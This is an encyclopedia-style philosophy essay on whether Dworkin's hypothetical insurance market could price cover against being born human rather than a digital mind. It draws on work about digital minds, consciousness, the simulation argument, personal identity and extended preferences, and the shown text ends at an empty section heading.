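# Hypothetical insurance against being born human rather than digital

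## How Dworkin's insurance market works

Hypothetical insurance is a device in political philosophy for working out what the lucky owe the unlucky. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set it out in 1981, in the second part of his article *What Is Equality?* He proposed that a society can find the answer by asking how much cover people would have bought against a misfortune if they had started with equal wealth and an equal risk of suffering it. Dworkin had in mind human misfortunes, such as blindness or a lack of marketable skills. But the device might also apply to whether a person has the luck to be a human being or a mind running on a computer.

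Suppose a human translator has decades left to live but can no longer find work, because machines translate better and for less. Suppose also that a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computers and has interests of its own, has plenty of work, but its operator will switch it off after a week. Neither chose their position, and each asks what society owes them. Their complaints are hard to compare directly, because one concerns income and the other concerns length of life. Under Dworkin's approach, we instead ask how much someone would pay to insure against each position before knowing which would be theirs.

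### The auction

Dworkin's argument begins with shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island, rich in resources, with rescue many years off. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything and that they will divide the island equally, but it is not obvious what an equal division would be. People want different things, so giving everyone the same amount of every good would not suit their tastes, while giving each person whatever it takes to satisfy them would disregard what others would have to give up. According to *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a Pomona College handout for a course on markets and well-being, a fair share has to depend on both the tastes of the person who receives it and the tastes of those who go without.

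The survivors adopt what Dworkin calls the envy test. A division of resources is equal only if, once it is complete, nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Envy here means that preference, not resentment. Passing the test is not enough to make a division equal, as May shows in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* (1995). If whoever divides the island's resources first trades them all for plovers' eggs and vintage claret, then hands these out, a survivor who detests both will envy nobody but will still have a complaint about how the bundles were made up.

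So the survivors hold an auction, in which each has the same number of clamshells to bid with. The auctioneer divides the island's goods into lots, and anyone who wants only part of a lot can ask to have it split. The auctioneer then proposes a price for each lot and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one willing buyer. The auctioneer repeats this process until nobody objects to the lots or the prices, and then sells the goods. The outcome passes the envy test, because any survivor who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bid for it with the same number of shells.

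These prices also measure what others give up for each person's share, since goods that many people want are expensive and goods that few want are cheap. Two bundles can therefore be very different and still be equal. The Pomona handout gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming. Some survivors will still be disappointed, either because the island lacks what they care about or because too many others care about it too. Dworkin would not compensate them for this. Scarcity and other people's tastes determine the prices of resources, and May points out that a society that compensated people for them would have no fixed measure of whether a division is equal.

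### Ambitions, endowments and luck

The equality of the auction does not last. Survivors start to farm and trade, some fall ill, lightning strikes some fields and not others, and within a few seasons many would gladly swap places. Dworkin does not object to all of these differences, because the envy test compares whole lives, including the work behind each person's holdings. According to Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, the question is whether others would want a hard worker's wealth together with the talent and effort needed to produce it. Someone who would not be willing to work as hard has no complaint about the worker's greater wealth.

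This rests on a distinction between ambitions, which are what a person wants from life, and endowments, which are the powers and resources the person has to pursue it. Dworkin wants shares to vary with ambitions but not with endowments. Someone who prefers leisure to income, or who has a passion for rare claret, may end up poorer than the neighbours, because Dworkin counts tastes as part of the person and powers as part of the person's circumstances. The line between the two is contested, and May thinks it is the weak point of the whole theory.

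Dworkin distinguishes option luck from brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, a risk that a person should have anticipated and could have declined, such as losing a bet on a horse race. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that are not deliberate gambles, such as being hit by a meteorite. Dworkin concedes that the difference is one of degree, and many cases fall in between, such as a farmer ruined by drought in a region where droughts are known to happen.

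Dworkin accepts inequalities that come from option luck. If two people enter a casino with equal stakes and play the same game, one may leave with more chips, but both had the same chance at the same odds, and Dworkin's envy test compares their chances rather than their winnings. Forbidding such results would deny people a life with risk in it, which some of them want.

Insurance connects the two kinds of luck. Suppose that two survivors run the same risk of going blind and can buy cover on the same terms, but only one does. An accident then blinds both. The blindness is bad brute luck for each, but only one receives a payout. That difference results from a choice both were free to make, so the uninsured survivor has no claim on the insured one. If their risks or their chances to buy cover had been unequal, this argument would not justify leaving the uninsured survivor to bear the loss.

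### Cover for handicaps

People born blind cannot insure against blindness, because no insurer will cover something that has already happened, except at a price above what the policy would pay. Dworkin calls such conditions "handicaps", meaning a lack of bodily or mental powers that amounts to a shortage of resources. A survivor who is blind from birth enters the auction with the same number of clamshells as everyone else but fewer resources overall.

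Dworkin counts bodily and mental powers among a person's resources, but he rejects compensating those who have less until everyone is equal. Some conditions are so severe that a society could hand over nearly everything it had and still not make up for them. Powers also cannot pass from one person to another as land can. Dworkin instead uses an imaginary insurance market to decide how far differences in powers should alter the division of material goods.

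In Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market, everyone has equal wealth, so nobody can afford more protection than anyone else. Everyone also faces the same risk of each handicap, although the total number of people who will have it is the same as in the real world. The buyers know their own ambitions. In Williams's half of Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, they choose by their own values and attitudes to risk, behind a veil that lets them know how luck is spread across the population but not where they fall in it. The next step is to estimate how much cover the average buyer would take out. The state then collects the premiums for that cover from everyone as a tax and pays those who actually have the condition.

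In an example with invented figures, ten people in a community of 1,000 are blind, and the average buyer behind the veil would have chosen cover of 5,000 clamshells. The ten payouts total 50,000 clamshells, so everyone, blind or sighted, pays a tax of 50. A sighted person ends up 50 clamshells poorer than they were after the auction, and a blind person ends up 4,950 richer.

The buyers need to know their ambitions to judge what sight is worth to them. A painter and a composer, for example, might insure their eyes for different sums. The average level of cover hides such differences, and Dworkin treats it as a fallback. If a society could find out how much cover each handicapped person would have bought, it might pay each of them accordingly. It rarely can, so everyone with the same condition gets the same payout.

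The payout can be services instead of money. In *Justice in the Distribution of Health Care*, a lecture at McGill University, Dworkin (1993) applied the same reasoning to medicine. He asked the audience to imagine their own community changed in three ways. Wealth is fairly distributed, the public knows what good doctors know about the costs and benefits of treatments, and nobody, including insurers, has any information about which individuals are more likely to contract which disease. People's preferences stay the same. Dworkin argued that whatever this community would spend on health care through its members' own purchases is the just amount to spend, and that the resulting pattern of care is just. A real state can then use its best guess about those purchases to decide which treatments to include in the basic package it guarantees to everyone.

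The lecture also shows how the device limits what people can claim. Dworkin thought almost nobody would insure for machines to keep them alive in a persistent vegetative state, since the premiums would take money from the conscious part of their lives to pay for the unconscious part. On this reasoning, the state does no injustice if it declines to provide such machines. The same holds for any remedy that costs more than people would have paid to secure it. This is why Dworkin said, in a passage that Markovits cites in *How Much Redistribution Should There Be?* (2003), that the scheme mitigates bad brute luck but does not eliminate it. The blind survivor with 4,950 extra shells may still prefer to see, and Williams and Otsuka disagree about whether partial cover is enough for equality.

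### Cover for poor earning power

Like handicaps, differences in what healthy people can earn bring envy back after the auction. Dworkin still kept talents out of the auction, because selling them would lead to what he called the slavery of the talented. In Brown's retelling, Adrian is a gifted farmer, so the other survivors would bid high for the right to his labour. To keep control of his own working life, Adrian would have to outbid them, which would take most of his clamshells. If he would then rather write mediocre poetry than farm, he would have spent them on a right that does him little good.

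Dworkin therefore needed a separate policy for earning power, with a thinner veil. Its buyers know what they are good at but not what income it will bring them. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, written for an earlier run of the same course, describe buyers who know their ambitions and what it costs to pursue them, yet cannot tell whether their skills will be in demand. Dworkin hides the price of a talent because other people set it. Someone may regard a gift for languages as central to who they are, but what strangers will pay for a translation is plainly a circumstance. A translator whose work machines have taken over fits this policy closely, because the talent is intact and only its price has collapsed. How much cover people would choose against that is a separate question, which depends on how heavy the premiums would be for those who end up earning well.

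### Digital minds

Both policies were designed for buyers who share a biology. The case for running the market across substrates, the physical materials that minds run on, starts from the ways in which minds on computer hardware might differ from minds in brains. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), collects many of these differences. It considers machines with conscious experiences, desires, and the capacity to reason and make decisions for themselves. Such machines could have moral status, which means that their interests would count in their own right. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with a suitable architecture could be conscious, and note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. An insurance market for humans and digital minds assumes that minds of this kind are possible, since otherwise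 every buyer would be human and there would be nothing to insure.

The first difference is the cost of living. Computer hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of supporting a digital mind to fall well below that of supporting a human brain and body. A digital mind needs no house or transport, and virtual versions of such goods cost less than physical ones. Pollution, disease and biological ageing do not wear it down either. As an illustration, they suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life, which in a time of scarcity would be a strong case for giving it to the digital minds.

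Speed widens the gap between digital minds and humans, because computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire. Given enough hardware, a digital mind with humanlike abilities could plausibly think thousands of times faster than a person. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the length of such a life should be measured in experienced time. At a thousandfold speed, a calendar week contains about nineteen years of experience, so a digital mind with a calendar week left has a far weaker complaint than one with only seven days of experience left. Run-time, or how long a digital mind keeps running, therefore has to mean experienced time, and the mind in the opening case has a week by that measure.

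Shulman and Bostrom expect very short lives for economic reasons. Copying software is quick and cheap, so an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer version on the same hardware, whereas producing a human baby takes nine months. The operator has a reason to switch whenever the newer version earns more. If current software practice carried over, there could be huge numbers of minds that are psychologically mature, only days old, able to live for a very long time, and likely to be erased soon unless somebody pays to keep them running. They think such minds could have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life, or to other compensation. This claim depends on the moral premise that dying young when one could have lived long is a serious deprivation or unfairness.

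Cheap copying also affects humans. If producers keep adding digital workers until wages fall to about the cost of running one, those wages may be too low to support a human, or an obsolete digital mind that needs more hardware than its successors.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and so stands to gain the most from any given transfer. They prefer this term to "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick used when he introduced the idea as an embarrassment for utilitarians. A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary through low living costs, high speed, or a capacity for stronger or longer-lasting pleasure. The definition does not require that its interests matter more than a human's.

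### What there is to insure against

These differences give rise to three conditions that a buyer who doesn't know their own substrate might want to insure against. One is a design defect, where a digital mind lacks some mental or bodily power because of how its makers built it. For example, its memory might hold nothing for longer than an hour. Dworkin's handicap policy applies here almost unchanged, because a mind doesn't choose its architecture, just as a child doesn't choose its genes.

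A short run-time is a less familiar misfortune than blindness. Money usually compensates a blind person without removing the blindness, but computing time given to a mind that faces deletion prevents the deletion for as long as the payments continue. Services are therefore the obvious form of payout, but deciding where the payouts should stop is difficult.

The remaining condition is being human. This can be worth insuring against even when nothing is wrong with a person's body or mind. The translator is as able as ever, but can earn little, only because of what other minds can do and how cheaply they do it, while food and housing cost the same as before. Dworkin's earnings policy is the nearest model, but it is not exact, because its buyers know their talents and are ignorant only of what the market will pay for them, whereas someone insuring against being human cannot know even whether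 they have a body.

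## Whether a mind can be unsure what it runs on

Not knowing whether one has a body is stranger than the ignorance Dworkin asked of his insurance buyers. People do go blind or lose their livelihoods, and a buyer can easily imagine not knowing whether either will happen to them, but almost nobody doubts that they have a body. If ignorance of one's own substrate makes no sense, we can learn nothing from a market that depends on it.

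Three sentences are easy to confuse. "For all I know, I am digital" expresses sincere doubt. "I could have been digital" is about what was possible for a person, and someone can believe it while being sure they are human. "Suppose I did not know whether I was digital" only sets up a piece of reasoning, without expressing doubt or making a claim about what was possible. An examiner who has recognised a student's handwriting does the same when asking what mark a stranger would give the paper.

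### Knowing everything except who one is

Ignorance usually means not knowing some fact about the world, but a person can also be ignorant of their own position in it. Two American philosophers, John Perry and David Lewis, described this second kind in the 1970s. Perry told of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He already knew that somebody was making a mess, and he learned that it was him. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own position in the world self-locating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), the two most prominent accounts of them are Perry's and Lewis's.

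Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme version of the idea, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he lives on. Stephenson (2009), in notes for a course at MIT, explains that the gods can place themselves in logical space, the range of ways a world might be, but not in ordinary space. Robert Stalnaker has objected that such gods are impossible, because ignorance of who one is always involves ignorance of some ordinary fact. The insurance market does not depend on resolving that dispute, since on either view a person can fail to know which of two people they are.

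A person can be unsure in the same way whether her mind runs on a brain or a computer. Suppose a woman named Marta volunteers for a brain scan. Technicians will use it to make an emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as her brain would, and will run it inside a simulated copy of her hospital room. Marta knows from the protocol that two patients will wake with her memories the next morning, one in the hospital bed and one on a server, and that the technicians will shut down the server after a week.

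A patient wakes knowing that she is one of two patients, one of whom is simulated on a server. She knows where both are and what will happen to each, but not which one she is. Pinching her arm would not tell her, because a simulated arm hurts too. Since her doubt is sincere, she would have good reason to consider a real insurance policy against being the patient on the server.

### Whether the two patients would feel the same

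The case assumes that the patient on the server has experiences, and that they are enough like a human's for her not to notice a difference. David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) gives the best-known argument for this. It defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever those parts are made of. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

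Chalmers starts by supposing the opposite, that a robot whose silicon chips are organised exactly like his neurons could feel nothing. Between him and the robot there could be a series of systems, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. Somewhere along this series, experience would have to disappear. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of consciousness, which Chalmers thinks would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know.

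The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. Joe experiences the players' uniforms as tepid pink, but because his brain is organised just as Chalmers's is, he says and judges that he sees bright red. He is rational and his thinking works normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade and that the robot is conscious.

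This leaves open whether the robot's experiences are like a human's. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment, in which a surgeon installs a silicon backup for part of his brain, with a switch between the two circuits. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance" before his eyes, and he would never notice. Marta's case relies on this extra step, because she could tell which patient she was if life on a server felt strange. This step may be the weaker one, since Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger. Chalmers offered both arguments as reasons to find the principle plausible, not as proof.

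Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, doubts that anyone could carry out the replacement as Chalmers describes it. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he points out that timing matters in a brain, and that a chip would never match a neuron's timing exactly. As chips replaced more neurons, behaviour would change too, at first by a millisecond here and there, so there would be no reason to assume that experience stayed the same. He also thinks that consciousness may depend on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, and that a computer does not have those rhythms just because it calculates their values.

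Chalmers has replied that the simulation hypothesis does not need perfect simulations. Godfrey-Smith (2025) answers that he was criticizing the reasons people give for thinking that substrate does not matter, which he considers poor. Small differences would not remove Marta's doubt, because she has never been on a server before and would not know what a millisecond's difference in timing felt like. She would lose her reason for doubt only if the patient on the server felt nothing, or felt something obviously unlike human experience.

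Mogensen shows how the server patient could feel nothing without passing through a stage like Joe's. Suppose that an experience just is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity, as water just is H2O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through, there is no fact of the matter about whether the patient has the original vivid experience, and the patient definitely has no other. So the experience neither fades to pink nor vanishes when a particular neuron is replaced. This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that it belongs to the brain's activity as a whole, and both assumptions are contested. But it shows that someone can reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting consequences as implausible as he suggested.

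### Whether being conscious settles the matter

If only biological brains can be conscious, Marta can easily tell which patient she is. She is having an experience, so she must be the one in the bed. Chalmers accepts this inference in his book *Reality+*, writing that if simulations cannot be conscious, our own consciousness rules out our being pure simulations (quoted in Barta 2024, *Zombies in the Basement?*). Summers and Arvan reach a similar result from panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. They argue that if panpsychism is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat, which is still biological.

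But the inference only helps someone who knows that its premise is true. If Marta has read Chalmers and Mogensen and can't decide between them, she can't decide which patient she is either. Barta adds that the premise could be backwards, since experience alone can't rule out that silicon supports consciousness and carbon does not. This is implausible as a theory of brains, but it shows that consciousness is evidence of a biological substrate only given independent evidence about which substrates can be conscious.

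Some sceptics about conscious software do not hold the premise in this form. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Lerchner argues that running a program can never produce experience, because a physical process counts as a computation only under some conscious observer's description of it. Lerchner does not restrict consciousness to living things, and allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical make-up. On that view, a conscious being could infer that its experience does not come from software alone, but not that it is human.

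### The simulation argument

Marta has a special reason for doubt, because she signed up for the scan. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, would give everyone a reason. It concerns what Bostrom calls ancestor simulations, in which a technologically advanced civilisation recreates its own past on computers, with conscious inhabitants. The argument assumes that computers can support experiences like ours and then estimates what fraction of all the people who have such experiences are simulated:

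f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* explain the reasoning behind the formula. H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches the advanced stage, f_P is the fraction of civilisations that reach that stage, and N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those goes on to run. If every simulation contains a full population, the top line gives the number of simulated people per civilisation, and the bottom line adds the unsimulated ones. N is itself the product of two quantities, the fraction of advanced civilisations that want to run such simulations, f_I, and the average number that the interested ones run, N_I. H cancels out, which leaves:

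f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in a hundred reaches the advanced stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each of these runs a million. The product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous because advanced civilisations would have so much computing power. So nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, unless almost no civilisation reaches the advanced stage or almost none of those that do are interested.

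*On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012) describes the analogy with junk DNA that Bostrom uses to get from this fraction to what a person should believe. If 60 per cent of people carry a DNA sequence that has no observable effects, and I know nothing else that bears on whether I carry it, I should be 60 per cent confident that I do. Bostrom thinks the same holds for being simulated, as long as nothing in our experience distinguishes simulated people from unsimulated ones.

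Chalmers is sympathetic to Bostrom's argument but thinks Bostrom left out several ways it could fail. Conscious simulations might be impossible or take too much computing power, or those able to create them might decide it would be wrong to do so. According to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at about 25 per cent. Godfrey-Smith himself does not take the possibility seriously, partly because he cannot see why anyone would build such simulations in large numbers, whether for research or for fun.

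Birch objects that the argument requires us to be sceptical selectively. We have to trust the science on the physical limits of computers, or we would have no reason to think that advanced civilisations could run so many simulations. But we also have to assume that we have no good evidence that we have two real human hands, since that evidence would count against our being simulated. Birch sees no reason why our knowledge of computing should be more secure than our knowledge of our own bodies. If we are simulated, the computers we have studied may be nothing like the ones that run us.

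Chalmers replies that the argument works whether or not our evidence about computing is badly misleading. If it is, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation, and if it is not, Bostrom's original reasoning holds. This reply is clever, but its first half gives up what made Bostrom's argument distinctive. Birch points out that the argument was supposed to begin with ordinary science and lead to doubt, but someone who supposes that our evidence is badly misleading assumes that doubt from the start.

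Birch's objection does not apply to Marta. He grants that selective scepticism would be reasonable for someone who had grounds to think that the same experiences were occurring twice in one world, once in a brain and once on a computer, and that both subjects had the same evidence. He adds that, as far as we know, none of us is in that position. Marta's beliefs about hospitals and servers are true whichever patient she is, so she can trust them without knowing which patient she is.

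Even a successful simulation argument would contribute little to the insurance market. If our whole world were a simulation, the translator who has lost work to machines would be simulated, and so would those machines and everyone else the translator has met. Within that world, some minds would still have bodies that need food and housing, and others would still run on servers. The insurance market is about that difference, and the simulation argument would leave no one unsure which kind of mind they were.

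### Who could sincerely doubt

Some philosophers would reject even Marta's doubt. They hold that a person's evidence includes what the person actually perceives, so the patient in the bed, who sees a real ceiling, has evidence that the patient on the server lacks. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers with a thought experiment. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if the cat is real, you should be only 50 per cent confident that it is there. Similarly, Marta knows that one of the two patients is on a server, so she cannot tell which one she is by looking at the ceiling.

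A related dispute concerns the American philosopher Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil. Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth when its defenders make ten exact duplicates of him and announce that they will torture any duplicate who presses it. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, and so should not press the button. Many philosophers disagree and think the original has reason to believe he is the original. The exact probabilities are debatable, but Dr Evil would be reckless to feel no doubt at all after such an announcement.

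Both stories depend on people having matching experiences, but most digital minds' experiences would not match any human's. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds that are very fast or newly made. A very fast mind would know that it was not human because clocks seemed to move slowly, and a newly made one would know because it had no childhood memories. Chalmers accepts the general point. If he creates a trillion simulated people and none of them has the experience of creating anyone, he can be sure that he is not one of them.

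Sincere doubt about one's substrate is therefore coherent, but only close emulations of humans, and humans with reason to think such emulations of them exist, can have it. An insurance market that required this doubt would have hardly any customers, and it would exclude the digital minds whose lives differ most from ours, which have the most unfamiliar claims.

### Whether a human could have been digital

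Another objection is that "I could have been digital" may be false of every human being. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person's origin is essential to them. In his view, Elizabeth II might never have become queen, but she could not have had different parents. If Kripke is right, a human who came from a particular egg and sperm could not have begun as a program on a server, though someone else very like them might have.

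Animalism leads to the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and continues to exist under the same conditions as other animals. The view is unpopular, but Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues that denying it has awkward consequences. There seems to be a human animal wherever there is a human person, and the animal seems to think. Anyone who denies that we are these animals must hold that there are no such animals, that they cannot think, or that we are not the things doing the thinking where we are.

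The main rivals of animalism tie a person's survival to their psychology. Seemuth Whaley (2021), in *Are We Animals?*, illustrates the difference with a patient whose doctor moves her brain into a healthy body. The person who wakes up remembers the diagnosis and is delighted with the new body. On psychological theories, that person is the original patient, while an animalist would say the original patient is the organism left behind. A defender of a psychological theory might therefore allow that Marta could *become* digital by surviving as her emulation, but Kripke's argument would still rule out her having been digital from the start.

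None of this removes Marta's doubt, because people can be ignorant of necessary truths. If water is essentially H2O, nothing else could have been water, yet for most of history nobody knew what water was made of. An adopted child may not know who her biological parents were, even if, as Kripke thought, she could not have had any others. She might sensibly insure against a disease that ran in a family that, for all she knows, is hers, and it would be odd for the insurer to refuse because her parentage was never a matter of chance.

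Marta is in the same position as the adopted child. If animalism is true, the patient on the server never had a body and is not the woman who signed the consent form, and the childhood the patient remembers was someone else's. But Marta does not know whether she is that patient, and she could not find out from a proof of animalism.

Being human can count as bad brute luck in Dworkin's sense even for someone who could not have been digital. Brute luck requires only that the outcome not result from a deliberate gamble, and nobody gambles on their own origins. A child who inherits a disease through the very egg and sperm that made her has a handicap in Dworkin's sense, whether or not she could have existed without it. The objection would still matter if being human were bad luck only for someone who could have been something else, as a losing ticket is bad luck because it could have won. A human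 who could not have been digital would then have nothing to complain of.

### Which claim the market needs

People can take part in Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market without actually doubting their situation. Most people know that they can see, but they can still ask how much they would have paid for insurance against blindness if they had not known. Humans can ask the same question about being human. The market only requires them to suppose that they do not know whether they are digital, which they can do even if they are certain that they are human, and even if they could not have been anything else.

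A supposition can still fail if it is inconsistent, or if one of its alternatives leaves nothing to consider. Lewis's gods and Marta can know everything about two lives without knowing which is theirs, which suggests that this supposition is consistent. The second problem is more serious, because "suppose I were digital" describes a life that could go well or badly only if digital minds can have interests. The insurance market depends on the assumption that they can. In the debate over fading qualia, Chalmers's argument supports that assumption, while Godfrey-Smith, Mogensen and Lerchner show why it remains unproven.

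Buyers must also set aside more of what they know about themselves than in Dworkin's version. A person can imagine not knowing whether they are blind and still keep their childhood, their friends and most of their memories. To imagine not knowing whether they are human, they must set aside anything that would reveal the answer, including their body and their age, and a digital mind must set aside its speed and any memory of being copied. Buyers must still keep enough of their aims to have a reason to choose one policy over another.

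## What the buyers must still know about themselves

Dworkin's buyers choose insurance based on their ambitions, so a veil of ignorance used to price insurance against being born human must let buyers know their ambitions but hide whether they are human or digital. According to the notes from Pomona College, Dworkin has to show that someone could coherently describe people with this mix of knowledge and ignorance, and that insurers could set their rates by what those people would choose.

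Many ambitions would reveal whether a buyer is human or digital. A buyer who wants above all to bear and raise a child is almost certainly human, while one who wants to think a thousand times faster than a person, and so do a year's work in under nine hours, is almost certainly digital. The desire for bodily touch is even harder to leave out of what buyers know about themselves, because touch is part of what many humans mean by comfort, friendship and love, and a buyer who forgot ever having wanted to be held might not know what to want from other people.

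One remedy is to describe ambitions more abstractly. "Raising a child" could become "bringing up someone who depends on me", which a digital mind might do for a newly made one. But a woman who would be content to bring up any dependant has little reason to insure against being digital. If she wants to carry and nurse a baby, being digital would be a disaster that no payout could put right. Whoever describes the buyers' ambitions therefore has some control over what they will pay.

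### Dworkin's thinner veil

Dworkin faced a human version of this problem when, as May recounts, he considered hiding people's talents from them in the market for earning power. He rejected the idea because people develop their talents to suit what they care about, and the two are too closely connected to separate. He thought that if buyers had no idea what they were good at, too little of their personalities would remain for anyone to guess at their ambitions, even on average.

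This is why his thinner veil hides only what the buyers would earn from their skills. In his example, a computer uses data on everyone's talents and tastes and on the island's resources and technology to project the incomes that trade will produce. The buyers see the general distribution of projected incomes but not where they fall in it.

Dworkin admitted that handicaps and ambitions affect each other too, but thought this was manageable because some generalisations hold for nearly everyone. For example, most human plans go better with sight. No such generalisation holds for substrate, since some plans need a body and others would go better without one. In this respect, being human is more like a talent than a handicap, and Dworkin's reason for letting buyers know their talents is also a reason to worry about hiding their substrate from them.

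He also held that people cannot insure against being who they are, which for him includes their tastes. He made an exception for tastes people would rather not have. Someone who craves nicotine but wishes they didn't can treat the craving as part of their circumstances, much like a handicap. By this rule, a digital mind that its makers built to crave work could insure against the craving if it wished to be rid of it, but not if it was glad to have it. This is a problem because makers who can install the craving can perhaps also make the mind glad to have it.

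### Four kinds of buyer

There are at least four ways to arrange the buyers' ignorance.

| Buyer | What the veil hides | What the buyer still knows | Where the design breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer who may become anyone | Which person the observer will be | Everyone's tastes, circumstances and attitudes to risk | People's attitudes to risk differ |
| A person with known ambitions | Substrate, earnings, living costs and run-time | Their own ambitions and attitude to risk | Some ambitions make sense on only one substrate |
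| An agent who buys for a principal | The principal's substrate and fortunes | Whatever the principal's instructions contain | The agent fills gaps with the agent's own values and caution |
| A person with a known substrate | Earnings, living costs and run-time | Their body or hardware, talents and ambitions | Nobody can insure against being human, or against a defect they know they have |

### An observer who may become anyone

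The economist John Harsanyi proposed the first of these in 1953. He imagined a single impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of a society. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, set out how this observer would divide a fixed amount of wealth among *n* people. If U(i, W) is the value to the observer of becoming person i with wealth W, the observer chooses the division that maximises

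(1/n) × [U(1, W₁) + U(2, W₂) + … + U(n, Wₙ)].

This observer has no personal ambitions that could reveal whether they are human or digital. But they still need a way to rank, say, life as a human musician on a small income against life as a digital musician with a month left to run. Philosophers call such rankings extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, including the tastes of the person who lives each one. In an example from *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016), Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena can prefer meat to fish for herself, but she can also have a preference between being Makena eating meat and being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish.

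Greaves and Lederman say that this preference concerns which position in the world is one's own, as John Perry's belief about the sugar in the supermarket did, though it may sound like a preference about an impossible event in which Makena is Laurence. They also think nobody needs a veil to have such preferences. A sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick, and a human can likewise prefer to be a particular digital mind while certain that she is human.

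Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences if the descriptions of the lives were full enough. When two people rank a pair of lives differently, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing. He proposed including that cause in the description of each life, after which the two people should agree.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. If c is the amount of comfort in someone's life, e the amount of excitement and t their age, this function could represent their preferences:

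U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

For someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.81 at age 30 to 3.93 at age 60, using natural logarithms. This rise doesn't show that the person likes ageing, because multiplying U by 100/t gives another function that ranks comfort and excitement exactly as before at every age but falls from 12.7 to 6.6 over the same thirty years. Neither function shows how the person feels about age, because age only determines the preferences and is not one of the things the person ranks.

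Broome says he prefers an academic's life, with an academic's values, to a financial adviser's life with an adviser's values, and he expects an adviser to prefer the reverse. Describing how each of them came by those values would not settle the matter, because Broome would still judge both lives by the values he has. The same is true of the choice between a human life and a digital one. A human may know that a digital mind would never miss being touched and still prefer a life that includes touch, while a digital mind may know all about human bodies and still think them a poor exchange for speed.

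If extended preferences differ, somebody has to combine them into one ranking. *Aggregating extended preferences*, a companion paper by Greaves and Lederman, finds that this raises a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. It recommends giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. How a human life compares with a digital one could then depend on which other kinds of life were being ranked.

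Greaves and Lederman raise a more basic difficulty for anyone who equates well-being with getting what one prefers and hopes to use extended preferences to compare people's well-being. Such a theory seems to need a principle of acceptance, under which, if Makena prefers meat, everyone else should agree that life as Makena goes better with meat. But Greaves and Lederman argue that rational people can reject this principle. Olga, who admires scholarship, might prefer that if she had a banker's tastes, she would still live as an academic, with those tastes unsatisfied.

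The theory then has three options, none of which they find attractive. It can overrule what people prefer for their own lives. It can require people's preferences to follow the facts about which lives are better and let them differ where there is no such fact, but then a single dissenter is enough to make two lives incomparable. Or it can require complete agreement, but then preferences and well-being depend on each other and neither rests on anything more basic.

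This does not rule out Harsanyi's observer, because well-being might consist in something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure. Broome is sure that people's well-being can be compared on some other basis, though he doubts that every pair of lives can be ranked. But the observer would need a measure of well-being that covered both humans and digital minds before the insurance market could open.

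### When attitudes to risk differ

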